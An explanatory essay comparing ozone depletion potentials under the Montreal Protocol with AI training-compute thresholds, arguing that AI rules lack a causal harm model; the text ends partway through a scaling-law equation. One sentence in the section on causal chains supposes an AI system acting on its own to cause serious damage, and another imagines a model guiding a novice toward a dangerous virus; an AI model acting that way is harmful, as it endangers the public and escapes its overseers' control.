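# Training compute and AI catastrophe: the missing harm model, compared with ozone depletion potentials

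## What the ozone treaty counts and what AI rules count

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty that limits how much of certain gases each country may make and use. Governments count the gases in tonnes and multiply each tonnage by the gas's ozone depletion potential (ODP), which measures how much ozone the gas destroys compared with the same mass of a reference gas, CFC-11. Laws and draft treaties on artificial intelligence count arithmetic operations instead, and impose duties or prohibitions once a developer uses more than a set number of them to train a model.

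The ozone treaty and AI rules each count a controlled quantity, meaning something a law or treaty measures and limits. Neither quantity does damage by itself. Refrigerant harms nobody while it stays sealed in a cylinder, and a multiplication on a chip is also harmless. A harm model is a chain of cause and effect from the controlled quantity to a harm, with a measured or estimated size for each link. Atmospheric scientists have built one for the ozone-destroying gases. For AI, researchers have measured parts of the chain, but no comparable model connects training operations to catastrophe, meaning death or destruction on a very large scale.

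### The ozone layer and the gases that thin it

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. According to *20 Questions and Answers*, a primer from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), about 90 percent of it is in the stratosphere, and the densest part, the ozone layer, lies roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up. If all the ozone in the atmosphere were brought down to the ground and spread over the globe, it would form a film about three millimetres thick. This ozone absorbs all of the sun's most dangerous ultraviolet radiation (UV-C) and most of the next band (UV-B). The UV-B that gets through raises the risk of skin cancer and cataracts, weakens the immune system, and can damage crops and aquatic life.

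Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, and to blow foam and clean electronic parts. Halons contain bromine and were used to put out fires in computer rooms, military hardware and aircraft engines. CFCs worked well as refrigerants partly because they hardly react with anything near the ground, which also lets them last long enough to reach the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks CFCs and halons apart and frees their chlorine or bromine. One freed atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before the air carries it back down and rain washes it out. Atom for atom, bromine is about 60 times as destructive as chlorine. Gases that carry chlorine or bromine to the stratosphere, and that the Protocol controls, are called ozone-depleting substances.

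### How the Protocol counts

The treaty limits the production and consumption of ozone-depleting gases. Company records make both easier to track than leaks from many old refrigerators. Production is a reasonable proxy for emissions because, as UNEP notes, most uses of these gases eventually release them.

The accounting rule is in *Article 3*, as UNEP publishes it. Each country multiplies its annual production of each gas by the ODP that the treaty lists for that gas, then adds up the results within each group of substances. It does the same for imports and exports. Consumption then equals production plus imports minus exports. The original 1987 version of *Article 3* has the same multiplication and addition by group.

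UNEP's *Annex A* lists the values for the gases that the treaty covered first. CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114 stand at 1.0, CFC-113 at 0.8 and CFC-115 at 0.6. The halons form a separate group, with values of 3.0, 6.0 and, for halon-1301, 10.0. Suppose that a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 in a year. Its calculated level of production for the CFC group is:

(1,000 × 1.0) + (500 × 0.8) = 1,400 ODP-weighted tonnes

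The country can bring that total down to 1,300, and so comply with the treaty, by cutting either 100 tonnes of CFC-12 or 125 tonnes of CFC-113. Cutting 10 tonnes of halon-1301 would also remove 100 weighted tonnes, but it wouldn't count toward this total because halons are in the other group, which has a separate limit. Governments therefore allowed weighted trades between similar gases, but not between CFCs and halons.

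The treaty's limits have tightened a great deal since 1987. The original *Article 2* capped CFC consumption at its 1986 level, then at 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998, while halons faced only a freeze. *Article 2A*, a later addition that UNEP lists among the current controls, cut the CFC limit to zero from 1996, except for agreed essential uses and some production for the basic needs of developing countries. The allowance for developing countries ended in 2010. The ODPs can also change. A footnote to the annex describes them as estimates open to periodic revision, and the 1987 text lets governments adjust them after a scientific assessment, by a qualified vote if they cannot reach consensus.

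### Training compute and the rules that use it

To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusts the internal numbers that determine its output. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation in this process, such as multiplying two numbers, and training compute is the total number of these operations used to train the model. Chip speed, which is easily confused with this total, is measured in operations per second. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second without pause would perform 10^25 operations in a little under twelve days.

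Training compute appeals to regulators largely for practical reasons. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argued in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a proposal for a single international AI laboratory, that computing power is physical, easy to detect and already monitored by the cloud companies that rent it out. Data and algorithms are harder to detect. A developer can also estimate the compute for a training run before there is a model to test.

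A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. The main thresholds differ in size, but much more in their legal consequences.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What follows above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of "high-impact capabilities", with extra duties | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
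| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency reports and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety and reporting duties | Signed in December 2025, with duties from January 2027 |
| MAGIC | 10^24 | Ban on training outside the international laboratory | Proposal only |

The European threshold is currently the most consequential of these. It creates a presumption about a model's capabilities, which the developer may contest. Ansari's survey *Beyond Training*, dated September 2026, lists the threshold as in force, although the technology lobby CCIA had called it "outdated" (Euronews, 2025). Ansari also points out that the European and US federal thresholds don't count inference compute, the operations a trained model performs when people use it.

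MAGIC is not the only draft treaty with a ceiling. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from an upper limit on training compute like the one Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, and imagines governments raising it in stages as AI becomes safer to develop. The rules on this list have very different consequences. A training run of 3 × 10^24 operations would be illegal under MAGIC but would fall below the threshold for the European presumption and outside California's rules.

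### Two chains

Set out link by link, the two causal chains look like this:

Gas emitted → halogen released → ozone lost → ultraviolet exposure → disease

Compute spent → capability gained → hazard created → harm done

"Halogen" here means chlorine or bromine. In the AI chain, capability is what a model can do, as shown by tests or by the tasks it completes. A hazard exists when someone, or an AI system acting on its own, could use that capability to do serious damage. For example, a model that can guide a novice through producing a dangerous virus poses a small hazard while it sits on a developer's servers with good security and strict filters. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, the hazard grows, though the training compute is unchanged. Harm follows only if somebody then tries, gets the materials and succeeds.

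Nearly every step from training compute to an AI catastrophe depends on human decisions, while the steps from CFCs to ozone loss mostly don't. Once a CFC molecule is in the air, chemistry and wind determine what happens to it, regardless of which company produced it or why.

An ODP covers only the first part of the ozone chain, from the emitted gas to the lost ozone. It can leave out skin cancer because ultraviolet light passes through thinned ozone in the same way whichever gas did the thinning, so the medical links are the same for all the gases and drop out when one compares them. The AI chain has no obvious halfway point of this kind. Capability is a poor candidate because skill at writing contracts and skill at designing pathogens lead to different hazards, and a FLOP count alone doesn't show which of these skills a model has. Hausenloy and colleagues defend compute as a proxy for capability,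 which covers only the first link.

A harm model also lets scientists estimate what a rule has achieved. In November the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) reported that the Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, by its average area over the season. It attributed the size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that holds cold air over Antarctica. Even in those conditions, Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting substances had still been at their peak of around 2000. Scientists could separate the effect of the weather from that of the controlled substances, and estimate how large the second was. Nobody can estimate with similar confidence how much a given cut in training compute would lower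 the chance of a disaster.

### What AI proposals have taken from the ozone treaty

People who write about AI treaties have cited the Montreal Protocol before, for other reasons. Hausenloy and colleagues end their proposal with it as evidence that countries can act together to restrain a dangerous technology. They recount how scientists found that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase them out, and industry moved to safer hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Their other examples are the secrecy of the Manhattan Project and an international agreement on access to medicines.

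The CFC ban is good evidence that such cooperation is possible, though its history is a bit less tidy than the paper's summary. By UNEP's account, industry first replaced CFCs with HCFCs, another family of chlorine-bearing gases, which do less damage to ozone. Many of the HFCs that followed are strong greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase down HFCs too. More importantly, the ban's success gives no reason to set the threshold for AI at 10^24 operations rather than at some other number.

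Finke looked at the ozone treaties for a narrower purpose, to learn how such agreements end. None of the arms control and environmental treaties in the survey contains specific criteria for dissolving the whole agreement. Neither work's use of the ozone example depends on the treaty's unit of account, and neither is a source for the comparison between an ODP and a FLOP count.

### Filters, caps and weights

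A number in a law can do quite different jobs, and each job asks something different of the harm model behind it.

The least demanding role for a compute count is as a filter, which picks out the cases that deserve a closer look. The European and Californian thresholds work this way. Missing a dangerous model, which then goes unexamined, is worse than catching a harmless one, which means some paperwork and testing for the developer. A filter can still be useful when the count is only loosely related to danger, provided that a better assessment follows. Ansari defends compute thresholds as this kind of pre-screen, which is not enough for governance on its own.

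A cap forbids anything above a certain amount, and a quota shares out an allowed total. The Protocol gave each country a ceiling based on its own 1986 level, and the 1987 text let smaller producers transfer part of their production allowance to other countries or receive some from them. The AI drafts instead cap each training run. Tonnes of CFC add up in the atmosphere no matter who released them, so it makes sense to limit a country's total. Ten separate training runs of 10^23 operations use as much compute as one run of 10^24, but they produce ten smaller models instead of one large one. A filter and a cap can use the same unit. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a lower "Frontier Threshold" for mandatory oversight and a higher "Horizon Threshold" for prohibition by default.

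The ODP of halon-1301 is a weight that counts one tonne of it as ten tonnes of CFC-11. This is a claim about relative damage, and it could turn out to be wrong. The Protocol now has a second set of weights for HFCs, which do not deplete the ozone layer. For these, UNEP's current *Article 3* replaces the ODP with a global warming potential, so the same accounting method covers a different harm.

AI rules mostly give every operation the same weight. The 2023 American order came close to an exception. It set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, in effect counting one operation on such data as a thousand ordinary ones. The order included no calculation to support that factor, whereas an ODP is calculated from a formula whose inputs chemists can measure.

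## How an ozone depletion potential is calculated and measured

A gas's ODP is the amount of ozone it destroys over its whole time in the atmosphere, divided by the amount that the same mass of CFC-11 destroys over its own. In *Ozone Depletion and Chlorine Loading Potentials*, a chapter of the 1991 international ozone assessment, Pyle, Solomon and colleagues expected models to calculate this ratio more reliably than the absolute ozone loss. An error that affects both gases equally cancels out in the ratio.

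### From a leaking refrigerator to lost ozone

Most gases that people release never reach the stratosphere. Rain washes some of them out, and the hydroxyl radical (OH), a reactive fragment of a water molecule, destroys many others by pulling off a hydrogen atom. CFCs hardly dissolve in water and contain no hydrogen. The ultraviolet light that could split them doesn't reach the lower atmosphere, because oxygen and ozone higher up absorb it. CFCs therefore last long enough for winds to mix them around the globe and slowly carry them upward, mostly over the tropics.

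Unlike CFCs, HCFCs contain hydrogen, and OH destroys most of them before they reach the stratosphere. HCFC-22 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 12 years, compared with 102 years for CFC-12, according to the data annex of the 2022 assessment (Burkholder and Hodnebrog, 2022, *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs*).

Once a CFC molecule has risen above much of the ozone, short-wave ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom. For CFC-11 the reaction is:

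CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl

The leftover fragment soon gives up its other chlorine atoms too. Each free atom can then go through a two-step cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Net result: O₃ + O → 2 O₂

The oxygen atom in the second step comes from sunlight splitting ordinary oxygen or ozone. The chlorine atom is a catalyst, since it comes out of the cycle unchanged and can start again. The cycle stops when the chlorine atom reacts with something else, often methane, and forms hydrogen chloride (HCl). Chlorine monoxide (ClO) can also bind to nitrogen dioxide and form chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Chemists call HCl and ClONO₂ reservoirs because they store chlorine in a form that does not destroy ozone. In most of the lower stratosphere, they hold nearly all of the chlorine that CFCs have released.

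Over Antarctica the reservoirs empty every winter. Inside the polar vortex, the temperature falls to around −80 °C or lower, cold enough for thin clouds to form even in the very dry stratosphere. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, the two reservoirs react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in late winter, it splits the chlorine molecules (Cl₂) into atoms. There are few lone oxygen atoms at this height, so the two-step cycle is slow. A different one takes over, in which ClO reacts with itself:

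2 × (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

Net result: 2 O₃ → 3 O₂

This cycle needs only cold, sunlight and a lot of ClO, and it can remove almost all the ozone from a layer of air several kilometres deep within weeks. Scientists measure the total ozone overhead in Dobson units, and the global average of three millimetres is about 300 units. According to NOAA, the total at the South Pole fell to 105 units on October 17, 2026.

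Bromine atoms attack ozone in much the same way, but they stay active for longer. They hardly react with methane, and sunlight quickly breaks up the reservoirs that bromine does form. About half of the released bromine in the lower stratosphere is therefore in an active form at any time, compared with a few percent of the chlorine. Bromine monoxide also reacts readily with ClO:

BrO + ClO → Br + Cl + O₂

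This reaction frees the bromine and chlorine atoms at once, without needing lone oxygen atoms. The damage from a bromine atom therefore depends partly on how much chlorine is around. The estimate that one bromine atom destroys as much ozone as about 60 chlorine atoms applies to the present stratosphere, and could be different in one with more or less chlorine.

### The formula

Early ODPs came from computer models that simulated the whole atmosphere in two dimensions, latitude and height. Pyle and colleagues reported that these models had no satisfactory treatment of polar clouds and could not reproduce the very low amounts of CFCs that researchers were finding in the polar lower stratosphere. Low CFC levels there mean that most of the molecules have already broken up and released their chlorine, so the models were getting the amount of chlorine wrong where ozone was disappearing.

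Susan Solomon and colleagues published an alternative in 1992 that replaced much of the simulation with observations. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, set it out in 2005 in a form equivalent to this one, for a gas x:

ODP = (f_x / f_CFC-11) × α × (τ_x / τ_CFC-11) × (M_CFC-11 / M_x) × (n_x / 3)

Here f is the fractional release factor, the share of the gas's chlorine or bromine that has come free in a given part of the stratosphere. α is how destructive a bromine atom is relative to a chlorine atom, and equals 1 for gases that contain only chlorine. τ is the lifetime, M the molecular weight, and n the number of chlorine or bromine atoms in a molecule. The 3 is the number of chlorine atoms in a molecule of CFC-11.

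The last two terms convert kilograms into atoms, since a kilogram of a lighter gas contains more molecules. The lifetime term accounts for build-up. If a factory leaks one kilogram a year indefinitely, the amount in the air rises until losses equal emissions, at which point the air holds τ kilograms of the gas. The release term gives the share of this stock that has turned into free chlorine where ozone is being lost.

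Chemists know n and M from the molecule's structure. The other inputs take a good deal more work.

Estimates of a gas's atmospheric lifetime start with laboratory measurements. Chemists shine ultraviolet light of known wavelengths through the gas and record how much it absorbs, which shows how fast sunlight will split it. They also time its reactions with OH and with energetic oxygen atoms. Small errors here can change the estimated lifetime a lot. In 1991, one model's estimates for halon-1211 ranged from 10 to more than 50 years, depending on how the model treated the gas's weak absorption at long wavelengths and the effect of temperature.

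Observations then narrow the range of possible lifetimes. *The return to 1980 stratospheric halogen levels* (Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to use them. One uses satellite measurements of how a gas thins out with height, together with laboratory splitting rates, to calculate how much of the gas is destroyed each year. Dividing the amount in the atmosphere by that annual loss gives the lifetime. Another method takes known emissions and finds the lifetime that best reproduces the concentrations measured at ground stations. A third compares two gases in the same samples of stratospheric air and calculates the unknown lifetime from the better-known one.

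To measure the release factor, scientists use balloons and high-flying aircraft to collect air from the stratosphere. They estimate how long ago that air entered, usually from a gas such as sulphur hexafluoride, which hardly breaks down and has been rising steadily at ground level for decades. Suppose the air entered three years ago with 500 parts per trillion of CFC-12 and now contains 380. Then 24 percent of the CFC-12 molecules have broken up, and the release factor is 0.24. In *Observationally-derived Fractional Release Factors, Ozone Depletion Potentials, and Stratospheric Lifetimes*, Tuffnell, Leedham-Elvidge and colleagues (2026) explain that in practice each sample mixes air of many ages, and their calculation corrects for the spread.

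Researchers calculate α, which no instrument measures directly, using a model that combines laboratory reaction rates with balloon and satellite measurements of bromine monoxide and chlorine monoxide. It is probably the least certain number in the formula. The IPCC's 2005 report used 45, while recent work generally uses 60 for the middle latitudes and 65 for the poles.

### CFC-12, worked in full

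These are the inputs from the 2022 assessment. Tuffnell and colleagues reprint its release factors, and Burkholder and Hodnebrog list the lifetimes.

| Factor | CFC-12 | CFC-11 | Ratio in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional release factor | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.511 |
| Lifetime, in years | 102 | 52 | 1.962 |
| Molecular weight (CFC-11 on top) | 120.9 | 137.4 | 1.136 |
| Chlorine atoms | 2 | 3 | 0.667 |

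0.511 × 1.962 × 1.136 × 0.667 ≈ 0.76

Burkholder and Hodnebrog list 0.75, so the simple formula comes within about one percent of the published value.

The first two ratios almost cancel. CFC-12 stays in the atmosphere about twice as long as CFC-11, but after air has spent a few years in the stratosphere, the CFC-12 in it has released only about half as large a fraction of its chlorine as the CFC-11 has. The remaining difference is that a tonne of CFC-12 holds roughly three quarters as much chlorine as a tonne of CFC-11.

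An estimate that leaves out the release factor can be badly wrong. Pyle and colleagues also tabulated a cruder index, the chlorine loading potential, which counts the chlorine a gas delivers to the stratosphere but ignores how quickly the gas releases it. CFC-115, which lasts for centuries, scored almost 3 on that index, but its ODP in the 2022 annex is 0.45.

### The 1987 flights over Antarctica

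The formula assumes that chlorine and bromine cause the ozone loss that instruments record. Pyle and colleagues called this assumption critical and considered it well justified at the poles and probably mostly true at middle latitudes. Much of the evidence for the poles came from an aircraft campaign in August and September 1987.

British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole two years earlier, and researchers had three competing explanations. The first was that chlorine chemistry on polar clouds destroyed the ozone. The second was that air circulation had changed, with ozone-poor air from below rising into the stratosphere each spring. The third was that a very active solar cycle around 1980 might have produced extra nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which then drifted down and destroyed ozone.

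NASA and its partners based two aircraft at Punta Arenas, in southern Chile. An ER-2, derived from the U-2 spy plane, flew south along the Antarctic Peninsula to about 72°S at an altitude of around 18 kilometres, inside the layer that was losing ozone. A DC-8 carrying remote-sensing instruments flew lower and farther. James Anderson's group at Harvard built the ER-2's ClO detector. It mixed nitric oxide into the incoming air, which turned ClO into chlorine atoms, then lit the atoms with an ultraviolet lamp and counted the photons they gave off. Other instruments on the ER-2 recorded ozone, nitrogen compounds and nitrous oxide.

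On August 23, ClO was already far above normal inside the vortex, but ozone had changed little. By September 16, the day governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, ozone had fallen sharply too. As the ER-2 crossed the edge of the vortex, ClO rose to roughly one part per billion, about a hundred times its usual level, while ozone fell from more than two parts per million to about one. Ozone also dipped wherever ClO rose slightly for a few kilometres.

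Two air masses with different histories could also produce such a mirror image, so the other instruments were needed to identify the cause. Nitrous oxide comes from the ground and becomes scarcer with height, so air rising from below should have been rich in it. The plane found very little, which meant that the air in the vortex had sunk. The solar explanation required plenty of nitrogen oxides, but these were also unusually scarce, as expected if cloud particles had taken up the nitric acid and carried some of it down. Only the chlorine explanation fitted both results. The timing also supported it, since ClO was high weeks before most of the ozone loss.

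In *Free Radicals Within the Antarctic Vortex*, Anderson, Toohey and Brune (1991) also tested whether the chemistry could account for the amount of ozone lost. They used the measured amounts of ClO and bromine monoxide and laboratory reaction rates to calculate how fast ozone should disappear, then compared the result with the loss recorded on ten of the flights. They concluded that the chemistry could account for the loss, though the comparison depended on better laboratory rates and a better detector calibration than existed in 1987.

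The flights didn't show where the chlorine had come from. Volcanoes and sea salt also put chlorine into the air, though mostly in forms that rain removes. The clearest evidence of its source came in the 1990s, when a NASA satellite measured hydrogen fluoride in the upper stratosphere. CFCs release fluorine when they break up, and natural sources supply very little of it there. The amounts of fluorine and chlorine were consistent with the chlorine coming mainly from CFCs and related industrial gases.

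### How much the values have moved

Pyle and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in chlorine loading potentials at about 20 to 50 percent for many gases, mostly because the gases' lifetimes are uncertain. ODPs depend on the same lifetimes and also on stratospheric chemistry. For some halons, the new semi-empirical ODPs, calculated for polar regions, were up to twice the model values. For HCFC-22, the semi-empirical ODPs were 20 to 80 percent above the model range.

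The treaty's values for the CFCs and halons date from that period or before and have not changed since. OzonAction's *Ozone Depleting Potential (ODP) of Refrigerants*, a fact sheet from UNEP's ozone office, calls them "reporting values". Countries report unweighted tonnes, and the treaty's secretariat multiplies them by these values, so every country's total uses the same weights. For some gases, the latest scientific estimates now differ greatly from the treaty's values.

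| Gas | Treaty | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 0.73 (2014), 0.75 (2022) |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 0.81 (2014), 0.82 (2022) |
| CFC-114 | 1.0 | 0.53 (2022), 0.52 (2026) |
| CFC-115 | 0.6 | 0.45 (2022), 0.28 (2026) |
| Halon-1301 | 10 | 15.2 (2014) |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 1.1 | 0.72 (2014) |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 0.034 (2014), 0.038 (2022) |

The 2014 estimates come from OzonAction's summary of that year's assessment, the 2022 estimates from Burkholder and Hodnebrog, and the 2026 estimates from Tuffnell and colleagues. By the 2014 estimates, a tonne of halon-1301 destroys as much ozone as 21 tonnes of CFC-12, compared with 10 tonnes under the treaty's values.

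Most of these changes can be traced to particular inputs. The 2010 assessment kept the 2006 lifetimes for CFC-11 and CFC-12 but adopted new release factors, and CFC-12's ODP fell from 1 to 0.82. The estimated lifetime of CFC-11, the reference gas, then rose from 45 to 52 years, while CFC-12's barely changed. This lowers the ratio of CFC-12's lifetime to CFC-11's by 12 percent, which would reduce the ODP from 0.82 to 0.72, close to the 0.73 given in the 2014 assessment.

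The ozone depletion potential of halon-1301 rose from 12 in 2002 to 16 in 2006, exactly the change produced by raising α from 45 to 60. For carbon tetrachloride, the lifetime changed most, from 47 years in the 1991 assessment to 26 in the 2006 assessment, after researchers found that oceans and soils absorb a fair amount of the gas.

Estimates for less-studied gases can still change a great deal. Tuffnell and colleagues measured four minor CFCs in stratospheric air and estimated that CFC-115 lasts 404 years, 260 fewer than earlier work had suggested. Their estimate of CFC-13's lifetime was 264 years shorter than the previous one, yet its ODP rose from 0.3 to 0.44. Even for the main gases, the 2022 assessment gave stratospheric lifetimes with uncertainties of 22 percent for CFC-11 and 15 percent for CFC-12. The ratio of these two lifetimes is probably better known than either lifetime, because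 the same light destroys both gases and the same winds carry them.

Even without measurement error, a standard ODP gives little information about when the damage happens, because it adds up the damage over all time. Pyle and colleagues warned that over the following decade or so, HCFCs and many halons could do two to five times more harm relative to CFC-11 than their ODPs implied, because they act quickly while much of the CFC-11 does its damage later. For gases that last less than about six months, the ODP also depends on where and when they are released, and Burkholder and Hodnebrog offer only representative values.

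The semi-empirical formula covers only halogens. Nitrous oxide, which comes largely from farming, destroys ozone through nitrogen chemistry, so scientists have to use models to calculate its ODP, currently 0.017. That is small, but people emit so much of the gas that its ODP-weighted emissions in 2020 were more than twice those of all CFCs combined, according to NOAA's web edition of the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022). The Montreal Protocol doesn't control nitrous oxide.

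The treaty's weights are off by a third or more for several gases, and by about half for CFC-114. They are still far more accurate than equal weights, which, relative to CFC-11, would understate halon-1301 by a factor of 15 and overstate HCFC-22 by a factor of about 26.

### From thinner ozone to skin cancer

Other research has to carry the chain from lost ozone on to people's health.

The step from ozone to ultraviolet light is mostly well-established physics. Scientists have measured in the laboratory how strongly ozone absorbs each wavelength, and they calculate from this that 1 percent less ozone lets through a little over 1 percent more of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn. This was harder to confirm outdoors, because clouds and haze also change how much of that light reaches the ground. In 1999, Richard McKenzie and colleagues reported that at Lauder, New Zealand, where the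 air is clean, peak summer levels of sunburning light had risen by about 12 percent over the decade as ozone declined, in line with the calculation.

Researchers used three kinds of evidence to link ultraviolet light to skin cancer. Experiments on hairless mice showed which wavelengths cause skin tumours, and UV-B was the most potent. Comparisons of light-skinned populations at different latitudes showed how cancer rates rise with the dose. Geneticists later found mutations characteristic of ultraviolet damage in many human skin tumours. A common estimate from the mouse and population data is that a lasting 1 percent increase in ultraviolet exposure raises the incidence of squamous cell carcinoma by about 2.5 percent and of basal cell carcinoma by about 1.4 percent. These are the most common skin cancers, and they are seldom fatal.

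Melanoma kills a far larger share of the people who get it, and its link to ozone is known less precisely. Sunlight is an established cause, but the risk seems to depend on occasional severe burns, especially in childhood, as well as on the total dose. This makes it hard to predict how many extra cases a small rise in average exposure would cause.

Slaper, Velders and colleagues (1996), in *Estimates of Ozone Depletion and Skin Cancer Incidence*, modelled every step from emissions of ozone-depleting gases to skin cancer. They projected that incidence would quadruple by 2100 with no restrictions on the gases. Under the original 1987 treaty it would double, and under the much stricter limits that governments agreed in 1992 the increase would peak at about 10 percent around 2060. Nobody has counted the extra cancers directly, because the disease takes decades to appear, and beach holidays, clothing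 and better diagnosis have changed the recorded rates by much more than ozone has. That ozone depletion increases skin cancer is about as certain as anything in environmental health, but the size of the increase in any one country is much less certain.

### Checking the model against the atmosphere

An ODP ranks gases by what a tonne of each would do. To follow the state of the stratosphere as a whole, scientists use equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC), which combines all the ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in one index:

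EESC = Σ (n × f × ρ) for the chlorine in each gas + α × Σ (n × f × ρ) for the bromine

ρ is the concentration that the gas would have in that part of the stratosphere if none of it had broken up. Scientists get it from measurements at ground level, with a delay of several years for the air to travel. In 2020 there were about 497 parts per trillion of CFC-12 near the ground and 224 of CFC-11. Ignoring the delay, CFC-12 contributes 497 × 2 × 0.24, or about 239 parts per trillion, to the index, and CFC-11 contributes 224 × 3 × 0.47, or about 316. CFC-11 counts for more although it is less than half as abundant.

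If the model is right, cutting production should lower the chlorine in the stratosphere, and ozone should then recover first where chlorine affects it most. The first prediction has come true. NOAA's 2022 assessment reported that by 2020 the chlorine entering the stratosphere had fallen 11.5 percent from its 1993 peak, and the bromine 14.5 percent from its 1999 peak. Measurements of hydrogen chloride in the upper stratosphere also show a decline at a consistent rate.

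Ozone is recovering in the expected places, though not everywhere. It is clearly rising in the upper stratosphere, by about 1.5 to 2.2 percent per decade at middle latitudes, partly because carbon dioxide cools the air there, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. The recovery over Antarctica is clearest in September, when ozone is most sensitive to chlorine.

In the lower stratosphere at middle latitudes, models simulate a small increase in ozone, but observations suggest a small decrease. The trends are uncertain, and the assessment treated the mismatch as an open problem. For the world outside the polar regions as a whole, total ozone rose by only 0.3 percent per decade from 1996 to 2020, with an uncertainty at least as large.

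The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to chlorine levels. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was much larger, reaching 27.1 million square kilometres on September 18, about 90 percent of the size of the largest ever observed. The weather changed a lot between the two seasons, while chlorine levels hardly changed.

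Scientists can also use the measurements to estimate emissions without relying on countries' reports. CFC-11 has a lifetime of 52 years, so about 1.9 percent of it is lost each year. Without new emissions, its concentration would have fallen by about 4.3 parts per trillion between 2019 and 2020, but monitoring networks recorded a fall of 2.2 to 2.5. It would take roughly 40,000 to 50,000 tonnes of new emissions to explain the difference. NOAA's assessment, which uses a fuller version of this calculation, gives 45,000 tonnes, plus or minus 10,000. Much of that comes from old foams and equipment.

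In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported that CFC-11 was declining more slowly than expected, and the gap was too large to be explained by emissions from old equipment. They inferred that someone in eastern Asia was making CFC-11 again, years after global production was supposed to have ended. Regional monitoring then pointed to eastern China as the source of much of it, and emissions fell after 2018. The method depends on having the right lifetime for the gas. For example, if CFC-115 breaks down as quickly as Tuffnell and colleagues estimate, factories must have been releasing more of it than previously thought.

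The assessment panel revises its outlook every four years. The full report of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due at the end of this year, and a 55-page executive summary is already out. One of the main figures in each edition is the year in which EESC at middle latitudes is expected to return to its 1980 level. The estimate moved from 2049 in the 2006 assessment to 2066 in the 2022 assessment, a delay of 17 years.

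Lickley and colleagues attributed between four and five years of the delay to a change in the definition of EESC. The newer version gives more weight to air that has spent a long time in the stratosphere, so the index lags further behind changes at the surface. When they recalculated every projection with the same definition, a delay of 12.6 years remained. About 4 of those years came from better estimates of the gas still in old equipment and foam, 3.5 from revised lifetimes, 3 from underestimated emissions of carbon tetrachloride and 1 from corrected historical concentrations.

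The forecasts went wrong mainly because scientists had misjudged how much gas people were still storing and leaking, and how long it would last, which doesn't cast doubt on the chemistry. Governments could still reduce some of the leaks. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting gases that factories use as raw material for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5 percent of this material escapes. By the 2022 assessment's estimate, eliminating these leaks would bring the return to 1980 levels forward by almost four years.

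## From training compute to model capability

The link from compute to capability is the best-measured part of the AI chain. Researchers have fitted equations that hold across many orders of magnitude of compute. These equations predict how well a model guesses text, but regulators want to know what the model can do.

### Scaling laws

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The compute this takes depends on two numbers:

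C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter for each token, so C ≈ 6ND.

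Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022, has 70 billion parameters, and its training data came to 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 6 percent of the European Union's threshold.

Researchers use loss to measure how well a model predicts text. They give the model text it has not seen, record the probability it assigns to each actual next token, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A lower loss means better predictions. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

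In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the version that most people now cite:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

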